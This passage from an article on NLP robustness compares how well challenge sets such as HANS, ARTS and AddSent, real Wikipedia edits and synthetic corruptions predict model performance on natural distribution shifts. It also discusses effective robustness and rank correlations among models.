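In 14 of the 101 combinations, at least one model scored over 90% on the ordinary test and lost no more than 3 points on the other dataset. Gupta and colleagues argue that further research on these combinations is unlikely to reveal much about robustness. Their criterion is generous because only one of the 19 models has to meet it, but small models often met it too.

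Models that classify the sentiment of whole reviews also scored well on their challenge sets. The best scores were 94.5% on the film reviews whose sentiment Kaushik and colleagues' workers had reversed and 95.7% on the ones that Gardner and colleagues had edited. These results don't conflict with the low scores on ARTS, because neither set tests sentiment about a single aspect, as ARTS does.

The results for inference were less even. The next table gives the best accuracy, in percent, among models that scored at least 85% on their own test set.

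| Challenge set for inference | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| HANS, all words occur in the premise | 98.9 |
| Glockner and colleagues' one-word replacements | 97.9 |
| Naik and colleagues' stress tests | 76.8 to 90.6, depending on the test |
| "Hard" part of MultiNLI | 88.4 |
| "Hard" part of SNLI | 85.5 |
| SNLI pairs edited by Kaushik and colleagues' workers | 82.9 |
| HANS, complete grammatical unit | 71.2 |
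| HANS, unbroken stretch of the premise | 70.3 |

Low scores like the last two would be good predictors of performance on natural text if the same models also lost about 20 points on ordinary data from a new source. Gupta and colleagues' results allow this comparison for a few models. "At most" means that the figure is an upper limit, inferred from the best result of any model.

| Model | Own test set | Other dataset | Challenge set |
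|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, trained on SNLI | 92.2 | MultiNLI: 88.9 | HANS, unbroken stretch: 70.3 |
| OPT-125M, trained to spot duplicate questions | 88.8 | Pairs of tweets: 85.6 | PAWS-QQP: at most 47.5 |
| Best model on AddSent, trained on SQuAD | 93.8 | Natural Questions: at most 66.5 | AddSent: 84.1 |

T5-3B lost 22 points on HANS but only 3 on MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a weak test of whether HANS scores predict performance on natural text, because many of the same shortcuts work on both SNLI and MultiNLI. On DNLI, an inference dataset drawn from dialogues, every model trained on SNLI lost at least 31 points. T5-3B's apparent loss on ordinary data therefore depends heavily on the choice of dataset.

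The tweets are a better example of an overly pessimistic forecast. OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, was trained on question pairs from the website Quora to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. It lost at least 41 points on the similarly worded pairs of PAWS-QQP but only 3 on tweets. Two tweets that share most of their words usually mean the same thing, so a model that relies on word overlap would often be right. Gupta and colleagues also left out the tweets that people had found hardest to classify, which may have raised the score a little.

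For reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a passage, the challenge set instead underestimated the drop on natural text. AddSent adds a distracting sentence to passages from SQuAD, a standard dataset built from Wikipedia, and this lowered the best model's score by 10 points. The same model scored at least 27 points lower on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google. Shortcuts probably explain only part of that drop, because the two datasets also differ in how the questions arose and in what annotators accepted as an answer. A challenge set doesn't measure the effect of those differences.

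### Real edits from Wikipedia's history

A more controlled comparison would keep the question and change only the passage, as a rule-based test does, but use edits that people made for reasons unrelated to testing models. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) did this with SQuAD. They replaced each Wikipedia passage, where possible, with a later version of the same paragraph. They kept only questions whose accepted answers still occurred in the new version, so the edits should preserve the answer.

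Wu and colleagues fine-tuned 16 models from the BERT family and scored them with a form of F1 that measures how many words the model's answer shares with an accepted one. The edits lowered the models' scores by at most 1.0% on the first version of SQuAD and 1.5% on the second, which adds questions that the passage doesn't answer.

They then searched for as many of the failures as possible and collected them in two challenge sets of 234 and 442 questions. Larger language models, which were not used to select the questions, also did worse on the edited passages. GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the smaller set and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the larger one, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.6% to 73.9% on the smaller set. Newer models would probably do better. The edits are real, but the selection makes failures far more common than in ordinary use, so these drops are no better than drops on synthetic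 examples at predicting how much performance a model would lose there.

Some apparent failures come from faulty items. When people checked 210 of the edits that had made a model fail on SQuAD 2.0, they could still find the correct answer in 86% of cases, but not in the other 14%. An edit's position mattered more than its type. Among answerable questions, editors had left the sentence containing the answer unchanged in 71.5% of cases where every model stayed right, but in only 34.5% of cases where a model went wrong. Some edits, including some vandalism, turned a wrong answer into a right one.

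The losses were larger on seven other datasets, where Wu and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average relative loss ranged from 4% on BoolQ's yes/no questions to 22% on DROP, whose questions require calculation. However, the edits may have changed some of the correct answers on DROP. If a question asks how many more points one team scored than another, correcting one of the scores changes the answer, even if the old number still occurs in the passage.

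Real edits that are meant to change the answer can be much harder than artificial ones. In the VitaminC experiments, a model trained on FEVER did far worse on real Wikipedia revisions than on evidence that people had edited for the dataset, so its good score on the artificial edits poorly predicted its performance on the real ones.

### Unfamiliar text that looks familiar

One reason why challenge sets forecast other losses badly may be that they differ from the training data in an unusual way. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into two groups. *Background features* b, such as whether a review concerns a film or a book, don't depend on the label y. *Semantic features* s, such as "best" or "boring", do:

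p(b | y) = p(b), but p(s | y) ≠ p(s).

A *background shift* mainly changes the first group, for example when a model trained on film reviews receives restaurant reviews. A *semantic shift* mainly changes the second, for example when a news classifier receives articles on a topic it has no label for.

Arora and colleagues then tested two ways of detecting unfamiliar text. One trains GPT-2 on the familiar data and treats text as unfamiliar if its perplexity is high, meaning that the model predicts it poorly. The other treats an input as unfamiliar if a RoBERTa classifier assigns a low probability to even the most likely label. The table gives the chance, in percent, that each method rates a random unfamiliar example as less familiar than a random ordinary one, which would be 50% for guessing.

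| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Perplexity | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Yelp reviews | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| News on five topics | News on other topics | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| MultiNLI | HANS | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| MultiNLI | Hypothesis + "and false is not true" | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| MultiNLI | Number test | 27.5 | 75.8 |
| MultiNLI | Antonym test | 4.5 | 55.3 |

Perplexity worked better for the background shift and confidence for the semantic one, but neither worked well on most of the challenge sets. The antonym pairs almost always had lower perplexity than ordinary MultiNLI pairs, because the hypothesis repeats nearly the whole premise and is easy to predict. Confidence did little better than guessing on these pairs, probably because the shortcut made the classifier confident in its wrong answers.

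Arora and colleagues conclude that challenge sets are a type of unfamiliar data that exploits the weaknesses of both methods. Gupta and colleagues take this as a reason not to assume that results on challenge sets apply to an ordinary change of genre. That seems sensible, but the evidence is about detecting unfamiliar data, not about how accurately models perform on it. The sets also differ a great deal, since perplexity detected HANS almost perfectly.

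Text can also look unfamiliar without causing errors. Perplexity almost always picked out the Yelp reviews, but the classifier trained on film reviews got 94.4% of them right, slightly more than its 93.8% on film reviews. If people checked only the inputs that looked unusual, they would see many reviews that the model could classify correctly and miss most antonym pairs.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

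Comparing models by how much accuracy they lose can favor a model that did badly on the original test. On the symmetric FEVER pairs, OPT-13B, a larger relative of OPT-125M, had the smallest drop of Gupta and colleagues' 19 models. Its accuracy was 78.75% on FEVER, 74.48% on the first version of the symmetric test and 79.63% on the second. OPT-13B had less accuracy to lose than BERT, which scored about 86% on FEVER in other experiments, so its small drop doesn't necessarily show that it is robust.

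Mistral-7B, which was prompted with a few examples instead of fine-tuned, appeared to gain about 20 points, from 36.08% on FEVER to 55.79% on the first version of the symmetric test. But both scores were close to what guessing would give, which is a third on FEVER, with its three labels, and half on the symmetric test, with its two.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, propose a better comparison, which is to judge a model's accuracy on new data against what models with the same original accuracy usually achieve there. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the new data, even though its accuracy falls much further.

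They therefore fit a curve β to the results of many ordinary models, so that β(x) is the usual accuracy on the new data for a model that scores *x* on the original test. The *effective robustness* of a model *f* is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the original test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new data. Suppose models that score 80% on the original test usually score 70% on the new data, and models that score 90% usually score 79%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −3.

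Taori and colleagues applied this to 204 image classifiers. One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that some of them had earlier helped to collect in the same way as the test set of ImageNet, the field's standard dataset. For classifiers without special training for robustness, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A synthetic test can improve on the ranking from the original test only if it identifies models that do better or worse on natural data than their original accuracy predicts.

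The synthetic tests hardly predicted robustness on natural images. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with average accuracy on artificially damaged images (blurred or noisy ones, for example) and −0.05 with the average accuracy drop under adversarial attacks, both common measures of robustness. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

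No single kind of image damage consistently predicted robustness to all the natural changes, though some were better predictors than others. Robustness to changes in brightness, for example, was among the better predictors of robustness to new collections of photographs. But training on images with altered brightness did not make models substantially more robust to such collections, so the correlation does not seem to be causal.

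Choosing synthetic tests more carefully may make them better predictors of performance on natural data. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) sorts 40 kinds of image damage into six categories, so that training on one kind tends to help with others in its category. It then compares the performance of 21 models on random selections of damage with their performance on five natural test sets. When selections of six kinds drew on all six categories instead of two, the average correlation with one natural set rose from 0.70 to 0.76. With 18 kinds, it reached 0.80.

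Laugros and colleagues measured the plain drop in accuracy, so differences in ordinary accuracy could account for part of these correlations. Still, the result suggests that a test battery should contain very different kinds of edits. By that standard, a battery with nine types of misspelling would gain more from a test of negation than from a tenth type of misspelling.

### Whether the image results apply to text

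Text models, like image models, can learn to handle one edit without becoming more robust in general, as training on "false is not true" showed. Taori and colleagues also cite a study of one-word substitutions by Belinkov and Bisk, who found that robustness to synthetic changes carried over to natural ones only to a limited extent.

But blur and noise don't change what a photograph shows, so they correspond to label-preserving edits such as typos. RevTgt and the symmetric evidence pairs change the content that decides the answer. A weak link between performance on blurred photographs and on new ones is therefore little reason to expect a weak link between performance on RevTgt and on real complaints.

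Language models may also differ more from each other than the image classifiers did, most of which were trained on the same ImageNet data. Larger and more varied training data was the main thing that made image classifiers more robust to several natural changes, but it helped little. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it cut the usual drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Developers of language models use very different pretraining data, so the original test may be a less reliable guide to how those models do elsewhere.

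Wu and colleagues tested part of this question by training six of their fine-tuned models on altered passages. Training on real Wikipedia edits narrowed the performance gap between original and edited passages on their challenge sets. Training on synthetic edits, such as changes to individual letters or words, also narrowed the gap, in some cases by more. In machine translation, however, Bremerman, Ren and May (2022) found in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* that synthetic variations in wording brought only some of the benefit of variations written by people.

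The narrower gap can be misleading. On the smaller challenge set, training on real edits reduced the gap for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, from 23 points to 12, but its score on the edited passages rose by only 4 points while its score on the original ones fell by 7. Part of that gain may come from how the questions were selected. The challenge sets contain questions that models of this kind had failed, so almost any retraining could raise the score just by changing which questions a model gets wrong.

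These experiments show what effects training on synthetic edits can have, but not whether a model that does well on synthetic edits will also do well on real ones, which someone choosing a model by its test score needs to know.

### Ranking sentiment models on mixed reviews

Xing and colleagues' results allow a small test of that for sentiment. They trained the same nine kinds of model on MAMS and tested them on MAMS's own reviews, which customers wrote. *Spearman's rank correlation* measures how well two rankings of *n* models agree:

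r = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of model *i*. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The table compares the ranking on MAMS with the rankings from several restaurant tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Test on restaurant reviews | All nine models | Without BERT-Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Original SemEval reviews | 0.67 | 0.88 |
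| RevTgt | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| RevNon | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| AddDiff | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All of ARTS (group score) | 0.98 | 0.98 |

ARTS as a whole ranks the models almost exactly as MAMS does, with only two neighboring models swapped. The original test's ranking matched MAMS less closely, mainly because of BERT-Sent, the model that never receives the aspect. BERT-Sent ranked fourth of nine on the original reviews but last on MAMS, where judging the sentence as a whole doesn't work. Without it, all the tests agree fairly well with MAMS, and the differences between their correlations mean little with only eight models.

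AddDiff predicted the ranking as well as all three rules together, while RevTgt did hardly better than the original reviews when BERT-Sent was included. That makes sense because a model must ignore opinions about other things to do well on a mixed review, and AddDiff tests this more directly than RevTgt does.

The agreement applies more to model designs than to finished models, because Xing and colleagues trained each design separately for the two tests. It was also found on a collection in which every review expresses mixed opinions. In ordinary restaurant reviews, only about one item in nine has a target whose sentiment is opposite to that of everything else. The original SemEval test might therefore rank models on such reviews more accurately than ARTS does.
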